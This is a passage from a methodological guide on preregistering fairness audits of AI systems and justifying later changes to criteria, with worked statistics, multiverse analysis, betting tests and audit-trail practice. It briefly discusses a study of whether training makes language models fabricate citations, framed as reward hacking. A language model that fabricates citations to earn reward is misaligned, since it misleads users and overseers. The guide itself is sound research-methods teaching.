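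Some planned steps turn out to be impossible or to take far too long. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, tested whether the later stages of training make language models invent more citations. The plan called for confidence intervals from 10,000 refits of each statistical model on simulated data. This would have taken about 19,200 hours of computing, so Naboulsi used a standard approximation instead and recorded the change before the last round of analysis. None of the registered decisions depended on the refits.

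A measure may also be unable to discriminate, as when the system selects nearly everyone.

A new legal requirement comes from outside the audit, so readers can check it easily, but it may still leave the auditor a choice. For example, the federal agencies' retreat from the four-fifths rule does not oblige anyone to abandon a threshold of 0.8. If an auditor abandons it after the pilot produces a ratio of 0.74, that result may have prompted the change, even though the law permitted it.

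The psychologist Daniël Lakens gives a different list of reasons for deviating in *When and How to Deviate From a Preregistration* (2024): unforeseen events, errors in the registration, missing information, violations of untested assumptions, and falsified auxiliary hypotheses. An auxiliary hypothesis is a background claim the test relies on, such as that managers' ratings are a fair record of who did the job well. Lakens argues that a deviation can make a test more or less severe, and can also make the conclusion more valid.

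Keeping a faulty plan can do more harm than changing it. Suppose the plan counts three replies to each prompt as independent observations, but the pilot shows a correlation of 0.6 among them. The test statistic will be too large by a factor of √(1 + 2 × 0.6), or 1.48, and a test with a nominal error rate of 5 percent will give a false positive about 19 percent of the time. Correcting the plan makes the test more severe. *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* warns that a strict reading of registration can lock researchers into a faulty plan, though it adds that deviations can also invalidate the statistics if they make the analysis depend on the data in ways nobody accounts for.

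### A blunt measure or an unwelcome result

It can be hard for an outsider to tell whether an auditor dropped a measure because it could not detect a difference between groups or because it gave a result the auditor did not want. Suppose an auditor who expects to find bias sees a gap of one percentage point in the pilot and replaces the measure, explaining that it "was not sensitive enough". That may be true, or the system may treat the two groups alike on that measure. The revised hypothesis in the triage audit raises the same question, because small gaps in the pilot prompted the revision.

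For demographic parity, simple arithmetic can often settle the matter. With two groups of equal size and an overall selection rate r, the largest possible gap is

Maximum gap = 2 × min(r, 1 − r)

If a system selects 98 percent of applicants from two groups of equal size, the gap between their selection rates cannot exceed 4 points, since the rates can be at most 100 and 96 percent. Every such system passes a 5-point limit, so the auditor has good reason to change the measure or write weaker applications. In the warehouse pilot, the model invited 34 percent of applicants, so the gap could have been as large as 68 points, and a small gap would have been evidence of how the model treats the two groups.

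The auditor can also plant a bias and see whether the measure detects it. After shuffling the group labels, the auditor changes some of one invented group's invitations to rejections until the gap in invitation rates is 10 points, then runs the analysis. If the analysis misses the planted gap, the measure or the sample is inadequate. If it finds the planted gap but found none in the real data, replacing the measure means discarding a result. Neither check requires the real groups' results, so the auditor can do both before seeing them.

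Drug companies face the same ambiguity. According to the trade publication Pharmafile, AstraZeneca's lupus drug anifrolumab missed its primary endpoint, the main outcome a trial is designed to test, in the TULIP 1 trial. That endpoint was SRI4, a measure of patients' response. The company then made another measure, BICLA, the primary endpoint of TULIP 2. A spokesman said that both measures were widely used and that an analysis of the drug's data supported BICLA as the more appropriate one. An outsider can't tell whether SRI4 was a poor measure or the drug did poorly on it. But the company tested the drug against BICLA in a separate trial, so it did not have to use the same data to choose the endpoint and to confirm the result.

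### What to ask about a proposed change

Evans (2007), in *When and How Can Endpoints Be Changed after Initiation*, says that changing an endpoint may have merit if the decision is independent of the trial's own data. To judge independence, Evans asks where the new information came from, whether anyone had reviewed interim data on the endpoint or related data, and who made the decision. A fairness auditor can ask nearly the same questions, and should also ask whom the change favors and whether the reason would have been accepted if the result had gone the other way.

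The question of what people had seen covers more than formal analyses. Evans points out that investigators may have a sense of how a trial is going before anyone analyzes it, and that even pooled results can suggest an effect. For example, if an audit covers equal numbers of men and women and the overall selection rate is 34 percent, anyone who knows that the vendor has published a rate of 40 percent for men can work out that the rate for women is probably about 28 percent.

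A decision made late can still be independent of the data. Evans describes a trial of two cholesterol treatments for patients who had undergone coronary bypass surgery. The investigators deliberately began without a primary endpoint. They planned to compare X-ray images of the arteries taken at entry and five years later, so no result could exist until then, and they used that time to define the endpoint.

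Outsiders are less likely to believe that a change was independent of the results if they learn of it only afterwards. In a trial of the diabetes drug pioglitazone, the executive committee added an endpoint after the trial had started and recorded it in a revised plan before unblinding the data. Critics still questioned the result, because an earlier publication had listed the endpoints without that one. The BMJ's *Stent trial researchers are accused of changing endpoints to suit results* describes a similar dispute over ISCHEMIA, an $84 million heart trial. Its investigators added hospital admissions to a primary endpoint of cardiovascular deaths and heart attacks, and critics accused them of acting unfairly by making the change quietly, shortly before reporting the results. An auditor who changes a criterion should therefore publish the change, or at least deposit a dated copy of it, before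 the main results exist.

Evans thinks the people who decide on a revision should know nothing about the endpoint results, which may rule out sponsors, investigators and any committee that has reviewed interim data. In that case, a trial can convene an outside advisory panel. A small audit can't afford a panel, but the auditor can ask one knowledgeable person who hasn't seen the group results to choose between the old criterion and the new one. That person needs only the blinded facts, such as the overall selection rate and the noise between repeated runs. The colleague who removed the group labels had access to them and so is a poor choice.

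A change that favors the hypothesis deserves more skepticism, though it may still be correct. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), a set of studies of how well language models check other models' work, discusses whether each amendment that followed an interim observation could have favored the hypothesis. Naboulsi used an automatic checker to look up citations and accepted the result when it classified one as real, but had committed to recording an amendment if more than 8 percent of those results proved wrong. In a hand check of the main data, 8 of 20 such results were wrong. Naboulsi then had a language model recheck 6,852 citations, which raised one of the main differences in the study from 12.6 to 28.4 percentage points. This correction is easier to accept than most favorable ones because Naboulsi had set the trigger earlier and recorded the amendment before fitting the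 main statistical models.

The opposite-verdict test from the discussion of value judgements also applies to reasons for revising a criterion. "The system selects almost everyone, so the gap cannot exceed 4 points" is a good reason whatever the auditor hoped to find. Nobody would have offered "The measure missed the bias that earlier studies had found" if the measure had found the bias, so it is not a good reason.

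Another of Naboulsi's amendments passes this test only in part. The registration listed 23 model versions, but Naboulsi collected 12 and noticed the shortfall only after one of the main predictions had failed to reach significance. The test's power was 73 percent, below the registered minimum of 80. Before adding three of the missing versions, Naboulsi committed to deciding when to stop by power alone and to publishing the result either way. The result was again not significant, with 83 percent power. Naboulsi would have had less reason to collect more data if the first result had been significant, so the second test gave the prediction a second chance to reach significance. As a rough guide, if the first test uses 80 percent of the final data, running both tests at the 5 percent level gives a false alarm about 7 percent of the time. Naboulsi published both analyses, so readers can take this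 into account.

### The cost of reusing the pilot data

Suppose an auditor pilots five independent fairness measures on a system with no true gap on any of them. The auditor keeps the measure with the strongest sign of bias against women and runs a one-sided test on it at the 5 percent level in the final data. The result is significant if the z-score, which is the estimated gap divided by its standard error, exceeds 1.645.

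Let f be the pilot's share of the final data. The combined estimate is f times the pilot estimate plus (1 − f) times the new one. The pilot's standard error is larger than the combined one by a factor of 1/√f, so the pilot contributes f × z_pilot/√f, or √f × z_pilot, to the final z-score. The same reasoning applies to the new data, which gives

z = √f × z_pilot + √(1 − f) × z_new

The selection did not use the new data, so z_new has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. But z_pilot is the largest of five such scores, so it has a mean of 1.16 and a standard deviation of 0.67. The final z-score therefore has a mean of 1.16√f and a variance of 0.45f + (1 − f).

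If the pilot supplies 40 percent of the data, the test statistic has a mean of 0.74 and a standard deviation of 0.88. The cut-off of 1.645 is only 1.03 standard deviations above that mean, so the statistic will exceed it by chance about 15 percent of the time. If the auditor uses only new data, the false-positive rate is the intended 5 percent. If all the data come from the pilot, the rate is 22.6 percent, as it is for the best of five tests.

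| Pilot's share of the final data | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 10% | 9% |
| 20% | 12% |
| 40% | 15% |
| 60% | 18% |
| 100% | 22.6% |

Even a pilot that supplies only a tenth of the data nearly doubles the error rate. The error rates are the same when a vendor who wants to pass keeps whichever of the five measures showed the gap furthest below the limit in the pilot. If the true gap is exactly at the limit on all five and the pilot supplies 40 percent of the data, the chance of wrongly showing that the gap is within the limit rises from 5 to 15 percent.

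The rates depend on how many measures the auditor tried and how closely those measures are correlated, so an auditor who kept no list of them can't calculate the rates. That auditor will also find it hard to answer Rubin's objection to unplanned departures, which is that nobody can count the alternatives.

*IatroBench* (2026), a test of what language models leave out of medical advice, included pilot data in its main analysis even though its registration excluded them. Of the 785 scores of one type, 540 (69 percent) came from a pilot, because only 245 of the 3,600 main responses had received such a score. If the researchers had also used that pilot to pick the most striking of five measures, the false-alarm rate would have been about 19 percent. The paper's table of deviations discloses the reuse and gives no sign that they chose a measure this way.

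Leaving the pilot data out of the analysis also lowers its statistical power. If the full dataset would have given 80 percent power, dropping a pilot that makes up 40 percent of it reduces the power to about 61 percent. To get back to 80 percent, the auditor has to collect two-thirds more new data than planned.

### The cost of moving the threshold

Suppose the auditor keeps the measure but raises the limit. The system's true gap is 0.05, the standard error of the estimate is 0.015, and the system passes if the estimated gap is no larger than the limit. With a limit of 0.05, it passes half the time. A limit of 0.06 is 0.67 standard errors above the true gap (0.01/0.015), so the system passes about 75 percent of the time.

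| True gap | Passes with a limit of 0.05 | Passes with a limit of 0.06 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 91% | 98% |
| 0.05 | 50% | 75% |
| 0.07 | 9% | 25% |

Raising the limit from 0.05 to 0.06 makes little difference to the system with the smallest gap but nearly triples the chance of passing for the one with the largest. An auditor who raises the limit only when the estimate falls between 0.05 and 0.06 produces the same pass rates as one who always uses 0.06, but appears to have kept the original limit in most audits. Requiring the whole 90 percent interval to lie within the limit, as in an equivalence test, lowers all these rates, but raising the limit still increases the pass rate for a true gap of 0.05 from 5 to about 16 percent.

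New data protect readers from flukes, but not from an auditor who has learned from the pilot roughly where the system stands and picks a standard it can meet. A measure that looked bad in the pilot by luck will probably look ordinary in new data, because the luck does not repeat. But a true gap of 0.05 would still be there, so a system with a 75 percent chance of passing the higher limit today will have the same chance with new applicants. If the auditor chose a measure because the system really does well on it, that good performance will carry over too.

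A new threshold needs a justification that does not come from the group results, such as a change in the law or a better estimate of the harm a given gap would cause. A pilot can also justify a new threshold without comparing women and men, by showing that the limit on the flip rate is below the noise between repeated runs.

### Choosing among four options

In their guide to reporting deviations from a preregistered plan, the psychologists Willroth and Atherton (2024) place deviations on a spectrum from strictly necessary to arbitrary. They consider a deviation probably justifiable if the study cannot proceed without it or if it unequivocally improves the research. Otherwise, they advise researchers to keep the plan and add the alternative as a supplementary analysis. They give changing the error rate, or switching from a two-sided to a one-sided test, as an example of an arbitrary change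 to avoid.

For an auditor, this leads to four options.

| Option | When it is right | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the registered criterion | It works, and the objection is a preference or a disappointment | The audit may answer a less useful question |
| Report old and new side by side | Both are workable, and informed people could prefer either | The two may disagree |
| Treat the new one as exploratory | The data suggested it, and no fresh data are available | No confirmatory verdict on the new criterion |
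| Register the new one and test it on fresh data | The old one cannot work, or the new one has to carry a verdict | New cases, time and the use of the pilot data |

Keeping the criterion is the default, and the auditor can still criticize it in the report. Keeping it is the wrong choice if no system can fail it, as with the 5-point limit and the 98 percent selection rate, because the audit would then certify every system.

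Reporting the results under both criteria is most informative if they agree. Naboulsi reports an uncorrected difference of 12.6 points and a corrected difference of 28.4. The conclusion does not depend on the correction, because both differences fall in the same category of a decision rule that Naboulsi had written after an earlier, exploratory study pointed in the opposite direction. *From Assistance to Autonomy*, the protocol for a survey about AI in facial surgery, commits its researchers before any data exist to publishing the result of the original analysis alongside every departure from the plan, including a merger of two scores if the pilot shows it is needed.

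If the registered and revised criteria might disagree, the auditor has to say in advance which one decides. Accepting a pass on either criterion gives a system two chances. Requiring both is never more lenient than using the registered criterion alone, but it makes fair systems less likely to pass. For example, a fair system that passes each of two independent criteria 80 percent of the time passes both only 64 percent of the time.

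Labelling the new criterion exploratory is honest and takes little effort, provided that the label appears next to the finding. Priest marks every claim in the complaints audit as confirmatory, secondary, post hoc or exploratory. Xu and Chen (2026), in *What Does a Harness Repair?*, went further and described all the results of one of their four registered studies as only descriptive, because they had failed to store certain file fingerprints before the first replication run. The drawback is that others may decline to act on an exploratory finding. Evans recounts a trial of aspirin among physicians, in which a monitoring committee recommended stopping because aspirin seemed unlikely to reduce total deaths, the primary endpoint. There was already evidence that aspirin prevented heart attacks, but the US Food and Drug Administration did not approve it for that purpose because heart attacks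 were not the prespecified primary endpoint.

To obtain a confirmatory verdict on the new criterion, the auditor registers it and tests it on fresh data. Evans recommends a similar approach for large trials, with one stage to identify endpoints and a second to test them, using only data from after the first. This option is usually the best for an auditor who has run only a pilot, because the main test has not begun. The auditor needs a new registration and perhaps a new sample size, but no extra round of testing. In the warehouse audit, all 750 new pairs cost $30. Testing a new criterion on fresh data is far more burdensome after the main test, especially in an audit of real hiring decisions, where the auditor may have to wait a year for enough new applicants.

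Xun (2026), in *Located but Not Releasable*, registered a second test after the first had failed. Xun was trying to make a small language model use causal information that it represented internally but ignored in its answers. The intervention had to bring a measure of the model's error below 0.08, but the result was 0.38. Records showed that a detector meant to switch the intervention on had not done so in any of the 2,400 cases that needed it. Xun then registered a design without the detector and kept the threshold of 0.08. This test also failed, with a result of 0.26. The malfunction was a legitimate reason for a new test, and keeping the same threshold made the second failure informative. However, the new outputs came from the same 50 test problems, so the data were only partly new.

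The new registration has to come before the results it governs. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, the researchers registered one analysis a day after computing its result, but wrote in the document that they had registered it first. They later withdrew the document. Willroth and Atherton advise researchers to update a registration only while the results are unknown, and to report any later change as a deviation.

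A survey of psychology journal editors suggests that admitting a change need not discredit an audit. Willroth and Atherton wrote to 170 editors, and 34 rated how a deviation from a registered plan would affect their view of a manuscript, from 1 (significantly negative) through 3 (neutral) to 5 (significantly positive). Deviations averaged 3.3 when the authors reported and explained them, and 1.3 when they came to light only during peer review. The sample was small, and the editors who answered may care more than most about registration.

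## Analyses that stay valid when the criterion is chosen late

An auditor can test a revised criterion on fresh data only if there is more data to collect. A vendor may limit the number of queries or withdraw the model, and an audit of past hiring decisions may already have used every case on file. Statisticians have developed methods that leave some choices open until the results are in. Multiverse analysis reports many analyses together, simultaneous inference gives error margins that stay valid when the auditor chooses a group later, and testing by betting lets the auditor stop at any time. Each method still requires the auditor to fix something beforehand, and the added flexibility has drawbacks.

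### Running every defensible analysis

A multiverse analysis tests one hypothesis with every combination of analysis choices that researchers consider justifiable. Each combination is a "universe", and the researchers report the results from all of them. Psychologists introduced the method in 2016 in response to their field's replication crisis.

Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023) applied multiverse analysis to fairness in *One Model Many Scores*. They used American census data to predict which low-income people under 65 have public health insurance, and measured the equalized odds gap between racial groups. Nine modelling decisions, such as which variables to leave out and what cut-off to use, gave 61,440 combinations. The gap ranged from 0 to 1, the whole scale, and was only weakly related to how well the models predicted. The choice of how to split the data between training and testing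 accounted for 37.5 percent of the variation in the gap, more than any other decision, and its interaction with the cut-off accounted for another 31.3 percent.

They then varied only how each model was evaluated. They compared white people with everyone else combined, or compared every pair of racial groups and took the largest gap. They also kept or dropped certain groups, and used seven test populations, including only Los Angeles and only US citizens. This gave 2 × 2 × 7 = 28 scores per model. For 94.51 percent of the models, the highest and lowest scores were at least 0.9 apart. Two models that they examined closely had gaps of 0.638 and 1.000, the worst possible, in the standard evaluation, but each had a gap of 0 in at least one other. A developer could therefore engage in fairness hacking without changing the measure.

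Small samples probably explain part of this spread. The largest gap between any two racial groups may involve a very small group, and the smallest made up about 0.01 percent of the data. In a test set of 20,000 people, that would be two people, whose true positive rate can only be 0, 0.5 or 1. Auditors can't distinguish this sampling noise from real disagreement between evaluations using a multiverse of point estimates alone, so they should also report an interval for each universe.

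Someone also has to decide which options are defensible. Simson and colleagues included the option of excluding minority groups because it happens in practice, although they strongly discourage it. Suppose a model passes 12 of the 14 evaluations that combine all minorities and none of the 14 that treat them separately. Its pass rate across all 28 is 43 percent, but an auditor who removes the separate comparisons from the list can report 86 percent. The auditor therefore needs to register the list of options, along with the main measure and any rule for reaching a verdict from the spread of results. In *Preventing Harmful Data Practices by using Participatory Input*, Simson, Draxler and colleagues propose using participatory input to guide these choices, so that the developer does not make them alone.

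No list can be complete, because the space of possible designs is "effectively unbounded", as Broden, Simson and Kern (2026) write in *Conformal Prediction and the Many-Worlds of Fairness*. They built 900 versions of a system that predicts long-term unemployment from German administrative records. Each version could answer "long-term", "not long-term" or, when uncertain, both, and its answer was supposed to include the truth for 90 percent of people. Across the versions, the median share of people whose answer included the truth was 91.1 percent for non-Germans. But it was 92.7 percent for non-German men and only 88.6 percent for non-German women, a difference the combined figure doesn't show. Models based on many decision trees gave a single answer more often, but their answers were also wrong more often for non-German women.

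For language models, a multiverse analysis should also vary the wording of the prompts. In tests of one model on a standard bias benchmark, *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (2026) found that superficial changes to the prompts changed the bias score within a single category by a factor of up to 57 and reversed the direction of the bias in several categories.

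*IPMAN* (2026), a paper on visualizing multiverse analyses, reports that researchers disagree about whether a multiverse should identify the choices that matter or support one overall conclusion. It cites a political science study with 3.6 billion combinations of analysis choices, far too many to judge one by one. For researchers who want an overall conclusion, *Post-Selection Inference for Multiverse Analysis in Mixed-Effects Models (PIMAX)* (2026) provides p-values adjusted for the whole set of analyses. A researcher can then pick an analysis after seeing the results and keep the intended error rate, as long as that analysis belongs to the set.

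### Bounds for many groups at once

An ordinary confidence interval is unreliable if the auditor picks the group with the most alarming result. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, construct bounds that hold for all the groups together, so the auditor can decide afterwards which to discuss. They need only the model's predictions on data that its developers did not use for training, and the true outcomes if the measure requires them. The method has five steps:

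1. Fix the measure, the family of groups and the target for comparison, such as the average false positive rate.
2. Calculate each group's gap from the target.
3. Draw a new sample of the same size from the data, with replacement, so that some people appear twice and others not at all. Recalculate every gap and note how far it has moved from its original value.
4. Divide each movement by a factor that depends on the group's size, so that small groups don't dominate, and record the largest result. Repeat this several hundred times.
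5. Find the value t* that 95 percent of these largest results do not exceed. Use it to set the error margin for every group.

If even the largest error stays below t*, so do all the others. For groups above a minimum size, the recommended version of the method gives the lower bound

Lower bound = observed gap − t* × σ / √P

where P is the group's share of the data and σ is the standard deviation of the measured outcome. Upper bounds work in the same way. A group with 4 percent of the data has twice the margin of a group with 16 percent. Below the minimum size, the margin grows much faster, and halving the group quadruples it.

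Confidence intervals must be wider to cover many groups together. A 95 percent interval for one group's selection rate extends 1.96 standard errors on each side. For the intervals of 50 separate groups to all hold at once with 95 percent confidence, each must extend about 3.28 standard errors.

| People in each group | Margin for one group chosen in advance | Margin for any of 50 groups |
|---|---|---|
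| 400 | ±4.5 points | ±7.5 points |
| 50 | ±12.7 points | ±21.3 points |

The auditor would need 2.8 times as much data to return to the narrower margins. Beyond 50 groups, however, adding more widens the margins fairly little. Going from 50 groups to 1,000 raises the multiplier only from 3.28 to about 4.05. The method of Cherian and Candès also accounts for overlap between groups. Black women, for instance, are included in both "women" and "Black people", so the errors for these two groups are related, and the margins can be narrower than they would be if the errors were independent.

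The guarantee is for large samples. In one simulation, bounds that should all have held at once 90 percent of the time did so only 81 percent with 200 cases and 88 percent with 1,600.

Cherian and Candès also applied their methods to the COMPAS risk scores. With 90 percent confidence, the share of high-risk defendants who reoffended was at least 1.87 percentage points higher for Black defendants than for white ones. They then looked for groups whose false positive rate was more than 5 points above average, using a looser standard that allows an expected 10 percent of flagged groups to be mistakes. This flagged nearly every group under 25. When they searched instead for groups in which a high-risk rating was less often correct, they flagged only women, women under 25 and white women under 25. The method can identify groups with a disparity on a given measure, but auditors still have to choose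 the measure.

An auditor who wants to leave the choice among several measures open has to divide the permitted error rate among them. Cherian and Candès do this for the two parts of equalized odds by auditing each at half the permitted rate. With a total of 5 percent, five measures would get 1 percent each. The auditor can choose the threshold late without dividing the error rate further. An upper bound of 4 points on the gap is equally valid whether a reader compares it with a limit of 3, 5 or 10 points.

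### Testing by betting

An auditor who runs an ordinary test at the 5 percent level after each of ten equal batches of data will raise a false alarm about 19 percent of the time. Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, offer a test that an auditor can check after every case. They imagine a skeptic who starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that the system is unfair. Before each round, the skeptic chooses a stake λ using only earlier results. The system then gives a decision about one person from each group, Y⁰ and Y¹, where 1 is favorable and 0 is unfavorable, and the wealth changes to

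New wealth = old wealth × (1 + λ(Y⁰ − Y¹))

If the system favors neither group, the multiplier averages 1, so no strategy can make money in the long run. Ville's inequality then implies that the probability of the wealth ever reaching 1/α is at most α. For an error rate of 5 percent, the auditor concludes that the system is unfair if the wealth reaches 20. The auditor may check the wealth as often as they like, because the inequality covers the whole history of the game.

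Suppose the auditor of the warehouse company's hiring model sends matched applications from men and women and bets that the model favors men, with λ fixed at 0.5. (The actual method adjusts λ as results arrive.) If the model makes the same decision for both applicants in a pair, the wealth stays the same. If it invites only the man, the wealth grows by half, and if it invites only the woman, the wealth falls by half. In this invented run, the third discordant pair favors the woman and all the others favor the man.

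| Discordant pair | Model invites | Wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Man | 1.50 |
| 2 | Man | 2.25 |
| 3 | Woman | 1.13 |
| 4 | Man | 1.69 |
| 7 | Man | 5.70 |
| 10 | Man | 19.22 |
| 11 | Man | 28.83 |

The auditor can first reject fairness after the eleventh discordant pair. If 14 percent of pairs are discordant, as in the pilot, this takes about 80 pairs in total. A one-sided exact test planned for 11 discordant pairs would have needed only nine to favor the man. The bet needs ten because it lets the auditor check the result after every pair.

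In experiments on credit, census and insurance data, the betting test usually detected unfair models sooner than repeated conventional tests with a proper correction. The number of cases needed to detect a gap grows roughly with the inverse square of its size, so a gap half as large takes at least four times as long to detect.

If the auditor tolerates a gap of up to ε, Chugg and colleagues subtract ε from the difference in every round. With ε = 0.05 and λ = 0.5, the skeptic now loses 2.5 percent of their wealth on each pair with the same decision. The skeptic also plays two games, one for each direction of bias, and must reach a wealth of 40 in one of them to reject fairness. Low wealth doesn't show that the system is fair, since the skeptic may have bet badly or run out of cases. To certify fairness, the auditor must bet against the claim that the gap is larger than the tolerance.

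### Changing measures during the game

Testing by betting lets an auditor check the results at any time, but not switch fairness measures after seeing them. Suppose the auditor opens five betting accounts, one for each fairness measure, with a wealth of 1 in each, and rejects fairness if any account reaches 20. If the measures are independent, the risk of a false alarm can be as high as 22.6 percent, the same as for picking the best of five ordinary tests at the 5 percent level.

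The solution is to divide the initial wealth of 1 equally among the five measures, giving each 0.2. If only the bet on one measure gains and the other four lose everything, that bet has to multiply its stake by 100 to bring the total to 20. Chugg and colleagues reach the same figure for five parallel comparisons between groups, where one game must reach 5/0.05 = 100. In the example above, the auditor would need 14 pairs favoring the man and one favoring the woman, instead of ten and one. At the same rate of discordance, this takes about 107 pairs in total instead of 80.

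If several measures make money, the total can reach 20 sooner. But a total of 20 shows only that the system violates at least one of the five criteria. To say which one, the auditor needs that measure alone to reach 100. *E-Values For Multiplicity Control In Multiverse Analysis* (2026) applies such betting scores to multiverse analysis, where they can combine evidence across outcomes, groups and data sets.

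The auditor can also move the remaining wealth to another measure, as long as the new bet is placed before its result is known. If the wealth has fallen to 0.4 on demographic parity, a bet on equalized odds has to multiply it by 50 to reach 20. The auditor can't replay the earlier rounds as if the wealth had been bet on equalized odds. The late choice is valid for the same reason as in a second registration, because the auditor tests it on data that are still to come.

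In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) use this freedom to search for groups that a system serves badly. The auditor tests one case at a time and may switch groups between cases, but the required performance and the minimum group size stay fixed. In the simplest version, if the required accuracy is 90 percent and the auditor bets on 70 percent, every wrong answer triples the wealth and every right answer reduces it by 22 percent. Three wrong answers and one right one are enough to reach 20. In their experiments, audits sometimes reached a conclusion with as few as 20 cases.

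An auditor who finds nothing may have looked in the wrong places. Zhou and colleagues therefore also test the claim that the auditor's strategy will eventually find a badly served group. Rejecting this claim means the system has passed this particular audit. This result supports a general conclusion about the system only if, given enough time, the strategy would find any badly served group that exists.

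### Choosing a method when access is limited

The methods postpone different choices, and their costs matter most to an outside auditor with a limited number of queries.

| Method | What the auditor must fix | What can wait | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiverse analysis | The options, the main measure and any rule for a verdict | Which universes to discuss | The results may support no single verdict |
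| Simultaneous bounds | The measure, the groups and the target | Which groups to report, and the threshold | Wider intervals, especially for small groups |
| Betting | The measure, or the division of the stake, and any tolerance | When to stop | Usually more cases than a well-planned fixed test |
| Registration and fresh data | Everything, before the new results exist | Everything, until then | New data |

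Suppose a system is biased on just one of five independent measures. If the auditor registers only that measure, a one-sided test at the 5 percent level has an 80 percent chance of detecting the bias. If the auditor uses the same queries to test all five measures at the 1 percent level, the chance falls to 56 percent. If the auditor uses a fifth of the queries for a pilot, registers the measure with the strongest sign of bias and tests it on the rest, the chance is only about 38 percent, because the auditor often picks the wrong measure from such a small pilot and has fewer queries left for the test.

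An auditor who is just looking for bias should therefore register a single measure only if they are about 70 percent sure it is the right one (0.56/0.80), and otherwise test all five. But an auditor who has to say whether a tool meets a particular legal or ethical standard should register the measure that expresses that standard, even if another measure is likely to show a larger gap. The pilot is a better option when its data don't use up the budget, for instance because the vendor limits access to the newest model but not to older ones.

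The measure also affects how many cases an audit needs. In *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026) fix a measure and a tolerance, then query one case at a time until the evidence favors compliance or violation, or the query budget runs out. Audits of equal opportunity, which compares true positive rates, needed many more cases than audits of demographic parity, partly because only people with a positive true outcome count. When the real gap was close to the tolerance, audits often ended without a verdict. Access to the model's scores as well as its decisions sometimes saved many queries, but helped little when the gap was this close to the tolerance. The betting test has an exact error guarantee, but Pitsiorlas and colleagues describe their stopping limits as practical thresholds without one.

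The auditor can also reduce error without sending more queries by spreading them across the test conditions. *BiAxisBias* (2026) compared ways of allocating a fixed number of queries in tests of language models. The average error was less than 2 percentage points when the queries covered the conditions broadly and 10.6 points when they were concentrated. *Audit Me If You Can* (2026) uses the answers so far to choose which inputs to send next, but the auditor still has to decide in advance which disparity to estimate and how small the error must be.

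Collecting fresh data later is risky if the vendor can change the model. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, the same model identifier produced a significantly different pattern of bias a year later. Providers gave between zero and six months' notice of changes and retirements. An auditor who plans a second test should therefore reserve some queries and run them soon after the first. The betting test remains valid if the model changes during the audit, but it tests whether the system was fair throughout, so a rejection may rest on the behavior of a version the vendor has already replaced.

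All of these methods still require registration. Without it, a reader who sees one account with a wealth of 20 can't tell whether the auditor bet on that measure alone or opened five accounts and closed the other four. Nor can the reader tell whether the auditor left groups out of a set of simultaneous bounds or universes out of a multiverse. For a small outside audit, the most practical arrangement is usually to register one well-justified measure and a betting rule, and hold back some queries in case the measure proves unusable.

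## Keeping a record that an outsider can check

Registering a measure, a betting rule or a list of groups persuades other people only if they can check what the auditor registered and when. To do this, they need an audit trail in which at least some of the dates come from someone other than the auditor.

### What the audit trail holds

A complete trail contains:

- the frozen plan
- the code that sends the prompts, reads the replies and calculates the measures, with its settings
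- the prompts exactly as the system received them, and not just the templates
- the model version the auditor requested, and the version named in each reply
- every run, including pilots, smoke runs and failures, with the raw replies and their times
- every amendment
- the final results

The audit trail should include failed runs, because a rerun gives the auditor a second chance at a good result. When an automatic check stopped one of Xu and Chen's runs partway through, they kept the 3,700 replies already collected and started again from scratch. The new run reproduced the text of all 3,700 replies, so readers can be confident that restarting did not change the result.

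Raw replies are worth keeping because the rule for extracting decisions from them can bias an audit. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, 251 of 248,400 replies did not follow the required format. In one model's tests, these replies were concentrated among certain types of founder and certain hours, and discarding them would have exaggerated that model's bias. Because the raw replies had been kept, a fixed rule could recover the decision from every one.

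Code often changes after the auditor freezes the plan. Naboulsi changed the two main analysis scripts five times and lists each change. Three affected only how a long computation ran, one stopped the program from rounding very small p-values, and one added optional calculations. Without such a list, a reader who noticed that the scripts differed from the frozen versions would have to work out whether the changes mattered.

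### Writing an amendment

Suppose the warehouse auditor has registered the plan and sent the first 100 of the 750 pairs. Some replies are blank because the model provider's content filter blocked them. The registered plan would exclude those pairs. An invented example of an amendment entry follows.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Date | October 14, 2026, 15:20 UTC |
| Old text | "Exclude any pair with an unreadable reply." |
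| New text | "Count a reply that the provider's filter blocks as a rejection. Exclude a pair only if a reply is unreadable for another reason." |
| Reason | A blocked applicant gets no interview, so excluding the pair could hide unequal treatment. |
| Evidence already seen | The first 200 replies, without names or pronouns. The filter blocked seven. Nobody has compared women with men. |
| Person | The auditor proposed the change. A reviewer who knew only the number of blocked replies approved it. |
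| Analyses affected | The equivalence test on all 750 pairs. The auditor will also report the result under the old rule. |

The entry quotes both texts in full because readers would not learn from a summary such as "clarified the exclusion rule" that blocked replies now count against the system. The entry also has to leave the original plan intact. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026), a study of errors in the notes that AI agents store for themselves, includes a table of every registered criterion, its date and the number of amendments. A script builds the table from the project's version history, so nobody has to copy the dates by hand. One experiment has three amendments, and the table still lists its original first criterion beside two revised versions.

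The same applies to test data. Naboulsi froze a set of 900 questions on May 22, 2026, then replaced 45 legal questions three days later because they concerned court opinions from 2023 or later, which the models might not have seen in training. Both versions of the file still exist, so a reviewer can compare them line by line.

### What the auditor had already seen

The most informative field in the record is usually the one for evidence already seen. The last column of Naboulsi's table of amendments states what evidence existed when Naboulsi wrote each one, and Naboulsi advises skeptical readers to start there. The column uses each amendment's original wording, not a later description. Three amendments affect how readers should interpret a registered result. Naboulsi recorded two of them before fitting the main statistical models and one afterwards, and says that readers should weigh the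 timing of the later one most carefully.

One of the two earlier amendments shows that a good date isn't enough. The study compared a prompt that asked for citations with one that asked only for a longer answer. The registration set out what Naboulsi would conclude if the citation prompt produced at least 5 percentage points more fabrication, or if the two were within 5 points of each other. It didn't cover the longer-answer prompt producing more, which was the result of a later exploratory analysis of a single model.

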